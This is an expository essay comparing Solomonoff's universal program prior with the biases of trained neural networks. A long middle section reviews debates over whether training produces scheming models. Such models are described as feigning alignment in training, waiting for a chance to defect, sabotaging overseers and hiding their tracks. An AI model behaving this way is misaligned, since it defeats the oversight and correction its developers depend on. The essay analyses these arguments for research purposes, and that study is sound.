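# Universal program priors and the priors of trained neural networks: where they differ

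## What a prior over programs is, and what a prior over networks is

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data, gives each program a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and predicts by averaging over the programs that still fit the data. These starting weights are called the universal program prior, or Solomonoff prior. No computer can carry out the full method, but researchers have used it as an ideal of learning from data, and some have used its notion of simplicity to argue about which goals a trained AI system will have.

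A neural network is a fixed formula with a large but finite number of adjustable numbers, which engineers set by a long numerical search. Like Solomonoff's prior, a network starts out biased towards some explanations over others. We need an exact account of both to tell whether the biases are similar.

### Many rules fit the same data

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example in which the rules that fit the data can be counted. An unknown rule sends each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range. An observer sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Asked where 0 goes, most people would answer 0, supposing that the rule leaves every number unchanged. But the observations fix only three of the rule's nineteen outputs, so 19^16 rules, about 288 quintillion, fit them perfectly, and equally many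 of those rules give each possible answer for 0. For example, x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), computed modulo 19, fits the observations and sends 0 to 9.

To prefer one answer, a learner needs weights. A *prior* is a set of weights over hypotheses, adding up to one, that the learner holds before seeing data. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the data that in fact arrived. The *posterior* is the new set of weights, which Bayes' rule obtains by multiplying prior by likelihood and rescaling so that the total is one again:

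P(h | data) = P(data | h) × P(h) / P(data)

A deterministic rule has likelihood 1 if it fits the data and 0 if it does not. Updating therefore only removes the rules that don't fit, and any preference among the remaining rules comes from the prior alone.

A learner that starts with equal weight on all 19^19 rules therefore learns nothing about 0, and its posterior still gives each answer a probability of 1/19. If it instead starts with a small bias, with one thousandth of its weight on the rule "leave the number alone" and the rest spread evenly, the result is different. The three observations eliminate all but one part in 6,859 of the evenly spread weight, and the favored rule ends with about 87 percent of the posterior.

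### Measuring simplicity by program length

Solomonoff's weights come from the length of programs. A *universal machine* is a computer that can run any program written for any other computer, given an interpreter. Alan Turing described one in 1936, an imaginary device with an unlimited tape for memory. An ordinary laptop is also universal, except that its memory is limited. Once we fix a universal machine that runs binary programs, the *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the machine print x. A different universal machine can give a different value, but the two values differ by at most an amount called the invariance constant, which does not depend on x.

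*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) compares a number made up of one thousand 9s with a random thousand-digit number. In the programming language C, a loop that prints "9" a thousand times takes 31 characters, or 248 bits at eight bits per character. A program that prints the random number has to contain the digits themselves, which take about 3,300 bits at about 3.3 bits per digit.

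Nearly all strings are irregular. There are 2^n binary strings of length n, but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs that are more than ten bits shorter than n, and each program prints only one string. So fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

### The Solomonoff prior

The Solomonoff prior gives a program p the weight 2^(−length of p). The probability of seeing data that begin with the string x is then a sum:

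M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

The sum counts each program only up to the last bit needed to produce x, so no program is counted twice. Equivalently, M(x) is the probability that the machine's output begins with x when its input is a series of coin flips.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* derives the preference for short programs from indifference, by treating all bit strings of some large length L as equally likely programs. Shorter programs get more weight because there are more ways to pad them to length L. A program that uses only its first k bits accounts for 2^(L−k) of the 2^L strings, a share of 2^(−k).

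In the example, the loop contributes about 2^(−248) to the probability of the thousand 9s, and the program that spells out the random digits contributes about 2^(−3,300) to theirs. The difference also affects prediction, where the probability of a next symbol is M of the string with that symbol added, divided by M of the string so far. After a thousand 9s, the program "print 9 forever" fits the string, and so do programs such as "print 9 a thousand times, then 3", but these must also specify the number 1,000 and the digit 3. If that takes twenty more bits, the second program has about a millionth of the weight of the first, and M predicts another 9 almost with certainty. After the random digits, every continuation adds about the same number of bits, so M gives each digit a probability of roughly one in ten.

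The prior M can also be written as a *mixture*, a weighted average over all hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a computable predictor, meaning a program that assigns probabilities to the next symbol, and its predictions are weighted by 2^(−K), where K is the length of its shortest description. (Strictly, the average runs over a slightly wider class, whose probabilities a program can approach from below.) The two forms agree up to a constant factor.

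### What the mixture guarantees

The case for the Solomonoff prior rests largely on one theorem about *log loss*. A predictor's log loss on a symbol is −log2 of the probability it gave that symbol before seeing it. The loss is one bit if that probability was one half, close to zero if the predictor was nearly certain of the right symbol, and large if it was confident in a wrong one. Probabilities multiply along a sequence, so the losses add up to −log2 of the probability the predictor gave to the whole sequence.

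Now let ν be any computable predictor, with a description K(ν) bits long. On every sequence x, the total loss of the mixture exceeds the total loss of ν by at most K(ν) bits, give or take a constant that depends only on the machine. The proof takes a few lines, and Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives it for mixtures in general:

1. The mixture's probability for x is a sum of terms, none of them negative, and one of the terms is 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x).
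2. So M(x) is at least 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x).
3. Take −log2 of both sides. The loss of M on x is at most the loss of ν on x, plus K(ν).

The proof does not assume that ν generated the data, or that the data come from any random source, so the bound holds even if an adversary chooses the sequence. If some predictor with a 10,000-bit description does well on a million symbols, the mixture does worse by at most 0.01 bits per symbol on average.

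Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) report in *Learning Universal Predictors* that Solomonoff induction makes fewer than N errors on a stream of bits generated by an N-bit program before predicting it perfectly. When a predictor guesses the likelier bit and is wrong, it had given the true bit a probability of at most one half. Each error therefore adds at least one bit of log loss, and the total loss is limited to about N bits.

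The theorem limits only the total error, so the errors may come late. It is also uninformative for short data, since over the first 5,000 bits the mixture could do no better than coin flipping and still satisfy the 10,000-bit bound. Simplicity plays a smaller part in the proof than the name "Occam's razor" suggests, because any prior that gives every predictor in the pool some positive weight w obeys the same theorem with −log2(w) in place of K(ν). Sterkenburg makes this argument and doubts that the preference for short programs helps explain why the method predicts well. He has a point about the theorem, but the program-length weights do determine which predictors the mixture catches up with early, and that matters a good deal for any finite amount of data.

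### Why no program can compute it

Computing M(x) exactly requires knowing which programs eventually print x. A program that has printed nothing after a billion steps may still print x later, and Turing proved that no general procedure can settle such questions, known as the halting problem. We can approximate M(x) by running more programs for longer and adding up the weights of those that have printed x so far. This total climbs towards M(x), but we can't tell at any stage how far below M(x) it still is. The predictions, each a ratio of two such totals, are even harder to approximate. Sterkenburg proves that no procedure can approach them steadily from below.

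No computable predictor has the same guarantee, by an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963. Given any program that predicts bits, we can build a sequence by running the program at each step and writing down a bit to which it gave a probability of one half or less. The program loses at least one bit on every symbol of this sequence. But the procedure that builds the sequence is itself a program, not much longer than the predictor, so another computable predictor gets the whole sequence right. The first predictor's excess loss therefore grows without limit, and the theorem fails for it.

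Programmers can compute only a truncated version of M. Grau-Moya and colleagues limit the length of the programs, the number of steps and the length of the output, and train networks on the strings that such programs print. The truncated prior approaches M as the limits grow, but with any finite limits it is still a computable predictor, so Putnam's argument applies to it.

### Networks and the functions they compute

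A neural network passes an input, such as an image or text coded as numbers, through layers to produce an output. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by *weights*, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function. The *architecture* specifies the number of layers, their widths, their connections and the nonlinear function. The *initialization* is the probability distribution, often a bell curve, from which the programmer draws the starting weights. The *loss* is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on the training data. For language models it is usually the log loss described above. *Gradient descent* calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss, moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. In practice engineers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates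 these changes in loss from a small random batch of data at each step.

The nineteen-number problem also arises for networks, on a larger scale. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied networks that read seven binary digits and output yes or no. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 possible functions, about 3 × 10^38. Their network had ten layers, each 40 units wide, and could express all of these functions. After training on 64 of the inputs, about 2 × 10^19 functions still fit, and a learner that chose among them with equal probability would do no better than chance on the other 64 inputs.

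Valle Pérez (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, named the *parameter-function map*, which takes a setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes. Many settings give the same function, and a random draw of weights is much more likely to produce some functions than others. The *network prior* P(f) is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes f before any training.

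A simple example is a network with a single unit that reads one binary digit x and outputs 1 if wx + b is above zero, and 0 otherwise. If w and b are drawn independently from the same normal distribution centered on zero, the network can compute four functions. "Always 1" and "always 0" each have probability 3/8, while "copy the input" and "flip the input" each have probability 1/8. These probabilities depend on the distribution of w and b as well as the architecture. Doubling the standard deviation of b raises the probability of each constant function to about 43 percent and lowers that of each of the other two to about 7 percent.

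The prior over networks resembles the coin-flip reading of M. In both cases, a random source feeds a fixed device, and a hypothesis is weighted by how many ways it can arise. This similarity does not imply that the two priors favor the same hypotheses.

### The network prior and the inductive bias of training

The network prior describes untrained networks. One could turn it into a learner by repeatedly drawing random weights and keeping only the draws that fit the training data. The functions those networks compute would follow the Bayesian posterior. Nobody trains large networks this way because it would take far too long. Gradient descent instead starts from one draw and adjusts it, so Mingard and colleagues define a second distribution, the probability that SGD from a random start arrives at a function f. *Inductive bias* is the wider term for everything in architecture, initialization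 and training that makes one data-fitting function more likely than another.

The single unit shows that the two distributions can differ. Suppose the only training example is that input 0 should give 1. Two functions fit, "always 1" and "flip the input", and their posterior probabilities are 75 and 25 percent. Gradient descent with a log loss, run in very small steps and stopped as soon as the answer is right, produces a different split. It changes only b, because the weight w has no effect on the output when the input is 0. Half of the initial draws are already right and keep the 75–25 split. In the other half, training raises b to just above zero, so the answer on input 1 depends on the sign of w, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. Overall, "always 1" has a 62.5 percent share. If training continues, b keeps growing and that share rises towards 100 percent. The network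 prior is the same in all three cases, so the differences come from the training procedure and when it stops.

The size of the difference in real networks is an empirical question. According to *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019), the prior is informative about the bias of trained networks only "as long as SGD approximates Bayesian inference" well enough. To guarantee good predictions on new data, Valle Pérez similarly assumes that training picks almost evenly among the weight settings with zero training error. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) draws the same distinction in the literature, between explanations based on the parameter-function map and explanations based on the dynamics of learning.

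### Where the two objects differ

The Solomonoff prior depends on a choice of programming language, and the network prior depends on an architecture and an initialization. Programs may have any length and run for any time, while an ordinary network has a fixed number of weights and does a fixed amount of computation for each answer. Random weights don't necessarily favor the same functions as random programs. Engineers often add weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero, but its relation to program length is not obvious. Solomonoff's method uses Bayes' rule to reweigh all hypotheses at once and predicts with a mixture of those that still fit the data. Gradient descent instead adjusts one setting of the weights step by step, and the trained network is a single hypothesis. Some short programs may also be impossible for any efficient learner to find.

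## How program priors are used to argue about learned goals

Some researchers have used program length to predict the goals of future AI systems. Their main worry is *scheming*, also called deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal later. A schemer might answer questions helpfully only because it expects engineers to retrain it otherwise, while waiting for a chance to act on its own goal. In training, it would look the same as a model whose goal is to be helpful. The training data fit more than one goal, just as the three observations in the nineteen-number example fit more than one rule, so any prediction of the goal has to rely on inductive bias.

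In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger imagined three people who all follow the Bible perfectly. Jesus Christ wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther wants to find out what the Bible asks and then do it. Blaise Pascal wants something else, perhaps to study mathematics, and obeys because he fears hell. There is essentially one way to be Christ and several ways to be Luther, but a Pascal can want anything. So Hubinger concluded that it probably takes fewer bits to specify a Pascal, the counterpart of a schemer, than either of the others.

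### Counting possible schemers

Joe Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, set out the arguments in detail in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He put the probability of scheming at about 25 percent for a goal-directed model, somewhat more capable than a human and aware of its own situation, that engineers train by standard methods. In his terms, *reward* is the score that training gives a model, and an *episode* is the stretch of activity over which training pushes the model to earn it. His strict counting argument runs as follows:

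1. A model that does not scheme needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward.
2. A schemer can get high reward with a very wide range of goals, as long as they reach beyond the episode. It might want paperclips, staples or happiness over all time.
3. So there are more schemers that get high reward than non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect gradient descent to select a schemer.

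Step 4 follows only if gradient descent picks among the successful models more or less evenly, and Carlsmith doubts that it does. If a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob prefers Mexican food, we can infer little from the restaurant counts about where he ate. Training can also overcome a very large imbalance. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, a ratio Carlsmith made up, and each step of gradient descent can halve the set of candidates. Then a hundred extra steps, a small number in a large training run, would cancel the imbalance.

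He gives more weight to a looser version, the hazy counting argument:

1. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer and still get high reward, provided that scheming is a good strategy for long-term goals.
2. So unless we have some further account of why training won't select a schemer, the possibility deserves substantial weight.

Carlsmith calls this version of the argument unprincipled and informal, but he finds it persuasive. It still depends on the number of goals. For example, a model might do well in training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises, but the same argument would not lead him to take that possibility seriously, because it depends on one odd goal.

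### Simplicity and speed

Neither counting argument mentions simplicity. The simplicity argument adds a claim about what training prefers:

1. Among models that get high reward, training favors those with simpler algorithms.
2. All these models need about the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so they differ in simplicity mainly through their goals.
3. Very many goals can motivate scheming, while few goals lead a non-schemer to high reward. The simplest goal of a schemer is therefore likely to be simpler than the simplest goal of a successful non-schemer.
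4. So training favors schemers.

Program priors enter at step 1. Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write the algorithm a network has learned, which Carlsmith compares to Kolmogorov complexity. Carlsmith prefers to count how many of its own weights the network uses to encode the algorithm, because a network has a limited number of weights and can use those it saves on one task to get more reward on another. The two measures can give different results. Carlsmith also warns against calling a hypothesis simple merely because it is probable, since that would make step 1 true by definition and useless for forecasting.

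Step 2 comes from Hubinger's talk, where he treats a model as a world model, an optimization procedure and an objective, and admits that real models may not look like this. A schemer's additional reasoning might take up weights of its own, and then the goals would not account for the whole difference between a schemer and a non-schemer. Carlsmith also finds it hard to believe that training would produce the simplest long-term goal available, as it should if it selected strongly for simple goals whatever path it took. A model trained to collect gold coins might then end up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen, although hydrogen never mattered in its training. He accepts that schemers can probably have simpler goals but expects the advantage to be small, because every capable model has to represent the more complicated concepts anyway.

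A preference for fast computation points the other way:

1. A schemer has to work out that its long-term goal requires good performance in training, and keep checking whether the time has come to defect. If it also sabotages its overseers' work, it has to cover its tracks.
2. A model that pursues the training goal directly can skip this reasoning.
3. Training favors models that need less computation, or that spend more of it on earning reward.
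4. So training disfavors schemers.

Hubinger accepts that deceptive models do worse on speed. A deceptive model doesn't have to store the training goal in its weights as something it wants, because each time it runs it can work out what training rewards. This shortens its description but requires more computation. Solomonoff's prior penalizes a program's length but not its running time, so the deceptive model benefits from the shorter description without being penalized for the extra computation.

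Carlsmith tries to weigh the extra computation that scheming requires against the benefit of a simpler goal. He imagines a network that takes fewer than 10,000 sequential steps for each input and supposes that a schemer spends ten of them deciding to play along. That is about 0.1 percent of its computation, and he judges that this outweighs the benefit. The numbers are rough, and he notes that they may not apply to models that loop, reason in parallel or remember earlier conclusions. The calculation fits current language models less well because they often write out long chains of reasoning before answering.

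### The objection to indifference

Three months after Carlsmith's report, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) argued in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that counting arguments for scheming fail. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Far more functions fit a training set and fail on new data than fit it and generalize, so by the same reasoning we should expect trained networks to overfit. But networks generalize, and one learned four-digit addition from only 992 problems. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting functions is not a way to predict which ones gradient descent selects.

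Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which gives every possible outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favor one. The probabilities then depend on how we divide up the outcomes. If we divide them into an event happening and not happening, every event has a probability of one half. Dice land on each face equally often only because people make them that way. Belrose and Pope think the hazy argument depends on the same principle, applied to an even vaguer set of "ways" to become a schemer.

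In a comment on the essay, Carlsmith defended spreading probability across possibilities, to some extent, when we don't know which is true. If one of a thousand townspeople is a murderer and we know nothing else, it seems reasonable to give any particular person a low probability, even though nobody set up the town to pick the murderer at random. He also thought that, before anyone had trained networks, it would have been reasonable to give overfitting a substantial probability. Training turned out to favor solutions with some property that overfitted solutions lack. He argued that, to draw a lesson about scheming from this, we have to say what that property is and show that schemers lack it too. If the property is simplicity, this becomes the simplicity argument again.

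I find that hard to dispute, but it also takes much of the force out of counting.

 

The number of candidate solutions matters much less once we have evidence about which ones gradient descent favors, as Carlsmith says. Belrose and Pope offer some such evidence. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior sharply when it notices subtle signs that it could escape. Belrose and Pope also object that "simple" often just means "likely", and they compare the simplicity argument to one for overfitting, in which a network that computes a constant outside its training set is simpler than one that generalizes. Carlsmith seems right to reply that a function that fits the training data and then switches to a constant has to contain the switch as well, so it isn't obviously simple.

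### Goals as descriptions of behavior

Belrose and Pope also reject the idea that a model has a separate "goal slot" whose contents drive everything else it does. In their view, a network learns many habits that different contexts trigger, and its "goal" is only a way of describing the resulting behavior. The goal slot matters to the counting argument because the philosopher Michael Huemer would allow indifference only over variables that explain the others. If a model had such a slot, his rule might permit a count over goals while forbidding one over behaviors.

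One argument against a fully separate goal slot is that it would hurt performance, because networks trained as a whole for a task generally do better than networks assembled from reusable parts. An accompanying example is a hospital system that asks a language model for many surgical plans, scores each plan for the risk of a malpractice suit and picks the one with the lowest score. Generating more plans would turn up some that fool the scoring program, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, but it would not make the system scheme against lawsuits.

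Carlsmith replied that people buy flights to New York because they want to go there, and that they represent this goal and plan around it. A model that plans as strategically as a person would have goals in a fairly strong sense. Belrose calls goals "somewhat useful fictions", but she also wrote that she and Pope did not mean to deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals. She described the section on goals as a fallback for readers who still accept some form of indifference. If some AIs are well described as having goals, it is still meaningful to ask which outcomes a model will plan towards. The objection is stronger against step 2 of the simplicity argument, which needs a goal that can vary while the rest of the model stays the same.

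### Hubinger's count over programs

Hubinger, also commenting on the essay, agreed that counting functions gives the wrong answer. He argued that one must count algorithms instead, because many programs can compute the same function, and simple functions are computed by more programs than complex ones.

His illustration uses the coin-flip reading of the Solomonoff prior. Suppose a program that draws a straight line through the data takes 20 bits, while memorizing the data takes 40 bits and leaves another 30 bits free to determine behavior on new inputs. If we count functions, there is one line and 2^30 ways to memorize the data. But if we fill an endless program tape with coin flips, it begins with the line program with probability 2^(−20) and with the core of any memorizing program with probability 2^(−40), so the line is about a million times as likely. The free bits give the memorizing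 programs no advantage, because the line program leaves those bits free too.

The same method gives his formal argument for deception:

1. Every model consists of a world model of n bits, a search procedure of m bits and an objective. The first two parts are the same for all models.
2. The simplest aligned objective takes a bits.
3. It takes l bits to say that an objective is long-term, and b more bits to say which long-term objective it is. A complete deceptive objective therefore takes l + b bits.
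4. Assume that l < a < l + b, so that the simplest aligned objective is shorter than any complete deceptive one.
5. A random tape gives an aligned model with probability 2^(−(n+m+a)).
6. Any long-term objective will do for deception, so the b bits can take any value. A random tape gives some deceptive model with probability 2^(−(n+m+l)).
7. Deceptive models are therefore 2^(a−l) times as likely as aligned ones.

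For example, with l = 10, b = 20 and a = 25, the aligned objective is 32 times as likely as any particular deceptive objective. But the 2^20 deceptive objectives together are 32,768 times as likely as the aligned one.

The result depends on counting only one objective on the aligned side. Another commenter pointed out that many objectives might track reward closely without being long-term, and Hubinger agreed. In the numerical example, 32,768 such objectives of 25 bits each would make the two sides equal. Hubinger also accepted that one could dispute l < a, although he expected even a complete deceptive objective to be shorter than the aligned one. He mainly wanted to show that a counting argument can predict both generalization and deception.

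### Whether the formalism describes networks

Belrose first objected to calling this indifference, since the prior gives short programs exponentially more weight. Hubinger answered that the weights come from fair coin flips. Both descriptions are accurate, and we learn nothing about neural networks by choosing between them.

Belrose's more important objection was that none of the reasoning about Turing machines necessarily applies to deep learning. Deep learning, she wrote, searches over the parameters of an arithmetic circuit "of fixed structure, size, and runtime", not over programs or circuits of varying length. Hubinger replied that one can easily restrict the formalism to algorithms of a fixed size, and that he usually does so. Belrose asked for an example. Whether the conclusion survives the restriction depends on what replaces program length in determining each algorithm's prior weight.

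Hubinger and Belrose also disagreed about the value of an imperfect formalism. Hubinger compared it to a proof checker, which catches mistakes in reasoning even though the assumptions may be false. Belrose thought relying on an obviously incorrect formalism was worse than having none. Hubinger also cited experiments in which he and his colleagues trained models to behave deceptively and found that later safety training failed to remove the deception from large models. A critic replied that the researchers had trained the deception in on purpose, so the result is weak evidence about whether ordinary training would preserve deception that arose by itself. That criticism is fair, and the result is even weaker evidence about whether such deception would arise.

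In a separate discussion, Belrose suggested that a simplicity prior would be good news for alignment. Hubinger strongly disagreed, writing that essentially all his hope for the inductive biases of networks comes from their "not being like an actual simplicity prior". Belrose replied that she did not mean the Solomonoff prior, and that she would be shocked if the simplicity bias of networks had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity.

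Neither Hubinger nor Belrose thinks the Solomonoff prior describes real networks well. Belrose granted that, if one assumed that prior, she might agree that it could lead to scheming, but she took this as a reason not to model machine learning that way. Hubinger argued that deceptive models win if a learner weighs algorithms by length and his other assumptions hold, and that the overfitting parallel doesn't refute this. Belrose denied that networks meet the condition, so both could be right.

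They disagree about how much of the conclusion applies to networks. It seemed to Hubinger that the conclusion holds under most realistic adjustments to the formalism, though he acknowledged that researchers had written up little formal analysis. He would be happy to count settings of a network's actual weights, but thought that nobody yet understood them well enough to do so effectively. A reply in the same thread added that such a count should use the network's initialization, so it would not rely on indifference at all.

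Hubinger returned to the subject in a talk, *Deceptive Instrumental Alignment*, which the research organization FAR.AI published in July 2024. Belrose has since worked on measuring networks directly. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) studies how likely a random draw of weights is to produce a given trained network, and connects that probability to description length. Such a method could replace some assumptions about the network prior with measurements, but applying it to the question of scheming would still require knowing which networks were schemers.

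## The choice of programming language at realistic scales

The numerical version of Hubinger's argument favored deceptive goals by a factor of 2^15 because the code for "some long-term goal" was 15 bits shorter than the code for the aligned goal. But a length in bits depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes lengths by at most a constant, which is the usual answer to this concern, but the constant may be much larger than 15 bits.

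### The invariance theorem

Let U and V be two universal machines, and write K_U(x) and K_V(x) for the Kolmogorov complexity of x on each. Because U is universal, it has an interpreter for V. This is a string of c bits that makes U treat whatever follows it as V would. For every string x, then:

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

The proof has three steps:

1. Take the shortest program that prints x on V. It is K_V(x) bits long.
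2. Put the interpreter in front of it. U now prints x from a program of K_V(x) + c bits.
3. The shortest program for x on U can't be longer than that.

An interpreter for U on V, c′ bits long, gives the same inequality in the other direction. Neither constant depends on x.

Moving from U to V can shorten a goal's description by at most c bits or lengthen it by at most c′ bits. The gap in length between two rival goals, A and B, can therefore shift by up to c + c′ bits, or 2c if the constants are equal. Suppose A takes 1,000 bits on U and B takes 980, so that B has about a million times the prior weight of A. If each interpreter is 300 bits long, A takes between 700 and 1,300 bits on V, and B takes between 680 and 1,280. B could then be anywhere from 620 bits shorter than A to 580 bits longer. The theorem guarantees that the order stays the same only if the original gap is more than 600 bits.

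A machine V that reverses the order is easy to build. V first reads one bit. If the bit is 1, V prints A and stops, and if it is 0, V hands the rest of the program to U. V is universal, and its interpreter for U is one bit long. On V, goal A takes 1 bit and goal B takes 981. Comparing whole classes of goals, as Hubinger did, doesn't help, because the same bounds apply to every program in a class, so the class's total weight can also fall by a factor of 2^c′ or rise by a factor of 2^c.

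These are worst cases. If the shortest programs for both goals on V are the old programs with an interpreter in front, both grow by the same amount and the gap stays at 20 bits. The gap changes only when the new language has a shortcut that helps one goal more than the other.

### How long interpreters are

A machine with a one-bit command for a particular goal is rigged, so it is fairer to ask about languages that people designed for other purposes. In *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic*, Tromp (2006) looked for a very small one. He encoded the lambda calculus, a notation in which programs and data are all functions, in bits: 00 defines a function, 01 applies one function to another, and a row of 1s followed by a 0 stands for a variable. An interpreter for this language, written in the language itself, takes 210 bits, and a universal computer takes 236.

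A later version takes 232 bits. According to the IOCCC, a contest for obscure C programs, the same machine takes 650 bytes in C, or 5,200 bits. Justine (2022) describes a closely related version that takes 521 bytes in machine code for ordinary processors. Interpreters for richer languages are much longer. *LambdaLisp*, an interpreter written entirely in lambda calculus for a Lisp with strings, 32-bit integers and object-oriented programming, takes about 164,000 bits.

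| Interpreter for | Written in | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatory logic (a relative of lambda calculus) | Lambda calculus | 124 |
| Binary lambda calculus | Itself | 232 |
| Brainfuck (a language with eight instructions) | Itself | 1,269 |
| Binary lambda calculus, 8-bit version | Machine code | 4,168 |
| Binary lambda calculus | C | 5,200 |
| Turing machines (Roger Penrose's design) | Itself | 5,495 |
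| Lisp with many features | Lambda calculus | about 164,000 |

Only the rows with two different languages give a constant for the theorem, and each constant is an upper bound because someone may find a shorter interpreter. Tromp reports that Leonid Levin wanted a measure of complexity that would differ from other natural ones by a few hundred bits at most. Even if we had such a measure, a gap of 20 bits would be well within that range.

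Small conventions in a language change program lengths by a noticeable part of 20 bits. In Tromp's encoding, "true" takes 7 bits and "false" takes 6, so the prior gives "false" twice the weight of "true". On the Lisp-based machine in Gregory Chaitin's *The Limits of Mathematics* (1994), the bound for joining two programs into one includes 56 extra bits. Hubinger adds the lengths of a world model, a search procedure and an objective, but not the length of the code that connects them. This omission doesn't affect the comparison between goals if every goal connects in the same way, but a difference of a few dozen bits in the connecting code could outweigh the difference between the goals themselves.

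Changing the programming language does not reverse large enough differences in program length. Suppose one function has a rule of 10,000 bits, while another needs a million bits because its outputs follow no pattern. If translating between two languages adds at most 5,200 bits in each direction, switching languages can change this 990,000-bit gap by at most 10,400 bits. So a preference for regular functions over patternless ones survives a change between such languages, but a preference between two goals with fairly short descriptions may not.

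### Growing data and a single goal

The constant matters little when predicting an ever longer sequence, the setting Solomonoff designed his theory for. Spread over a billion symbols, 5,200 bits come to about five millionths of a bit per symbol. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains that if some program generates the sequence, using a different machine changes the number of wrong predictions only by a constant.

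Sterkenburg points out that if we fix two machines and then let a sequence grow, its complexities per symbol on the two machines converge. But if we fix the sequence first and then choose the machines, the difference between its complexities "can be literally anything".

A goal has a finite description that doesn't get longer as training continues. More data could still outweigh the choice of language if rival goals led to different behavior in training. But a successful schemer and a helpful model give the training data the same likelihood, so the choice of language still sets the ratio of their weights, however much data there is.

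### Neth's dilemma

In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) examines the claim that the choice of machine stops mattering in the long run. He contrasts "natural" machines with "gruesome" ones. A program that prints 0 forever is shorter than one that prints ten 0s and then only 1s on a natural machine, but longer on a gruesome one. After ten 0s, a Solomonoff prior based on a gruesome machine may well predict a 1.

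Defenders of the theory reply that such disagreements disappear. Each Solomonoff prior gives every string at least some fixed fraction of the probability that any other Solomonoff prior gives it, so they all agree on which events have probability zero. A standard theorem of Bayesian statistics then implies that, with probability one, their predictions from the same data converge as the data accumulate. This still allows exceptions, and *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (Saarinen, 2025) extends earlier proofs that a Solomonoff predictor can fail to converge for particular random sequences.

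There is another stock reply, to the objection that nobody can compute these priors: we can use computable approximations. Neth argues that the two replies don't work together:

1. For any computable predictor, Putnam's construction gives an infinite computable sequence to which the predictor assigns probability zero.
2. Two approximations can have different blind spots, so one may rule out a sequence to which the other gives positive probability.
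3. The convergence theorem then no longer applies. By a theorem of Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, at least one of the two priors must give positive probability to *polarization*, in which shared evidence drives them towards maximal disagreement.

We could accept only approximations that agree on what they rule out. Neth answers that this would assume more about the world than that it is computable, and the universal prior was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary. We could instead hold the true Solomonoff prior and use approximations only to estimate its values, but Neth doubts that any physical agent can hold a prior that it can't compute.

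The dilemma removes a guarantee without showing that any two practical methods actually disagree. Trained networks are computable, so they never had the guarantee.

Sterkenburg takes the point about approximations further, arguing that for any computable prediction method, we can choose a universal machine and finite resource limits under which the method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction. We design the machine to emulate only that method within those limits. It can still run every other program, but only at lengths or running times beyond them. The claim that networks approximate Solomonoff induction is therefore empty unless we specify the machine.

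The word "simple" has a similar problem, because every predictor favors what is short in some code. Any probability distribution corresponds to a code in which an outcome of probability p takes about −log2(p) bits. Sterkenburg therefore objects when researchers use a compression program as a stand-in for K and treat the result as evidence of a universal preference for simplicity. His objection doesn't apply to a claim that specifies the language in advance. For example, measurements could disprove a prediction that a network's prior will follow program length in binary lambda calculus.

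### Machines that mislead an agent

A bad choice of machine can do permanent damage to a learner that acts. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that extends Solomonoff induction to decisions. AIXI weights all computable environments by a universal prior and takes the actions with the highest expected reward, measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

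They built what they call a dogmatic prior. Choose any computable policy π, such as doing nothing, and a small number ε, such as 0.01:

1. Define an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture as long as the agent follows π. After the first deviation, it gives reward 0 forever.
2. Form a new prior with weight 1/2 on this environment and ε/2 on the ordinary mixture. Everything in the ordinary mixture keeps some weight, so the new prior is still universal.
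3. While the agent follows π, the two parts predict the same observations, so the evidence never changes their relative weights. The punishing environment keeps about 99 percent.
4. Deviating can earn a reward only in the ordinary part, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.0099. Following π is worth the same in both parts. The agent therefore keeps to π for as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

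Requiring short interpreters in both directions isn't enough to exclude harmful machines like this one. The rigged machine needs only 7 extra bits to run ordinary programs when ε is 0.01. An interpreter that runs the rigged machine's programs on the ordinary machine has to describe π, ε and the ordinary machine, which doesn't take many bits if π is simple.

Leike and Hutter add that limiting interpreter length requires a reference machine to measure it on, which must also be chosen. The physicist Markus Müller had tried to avoid this choice by letting universal machines simulate one another at random, with short interpreters more likely. He looked for a stable distribution over machines, but no such distribution exists.

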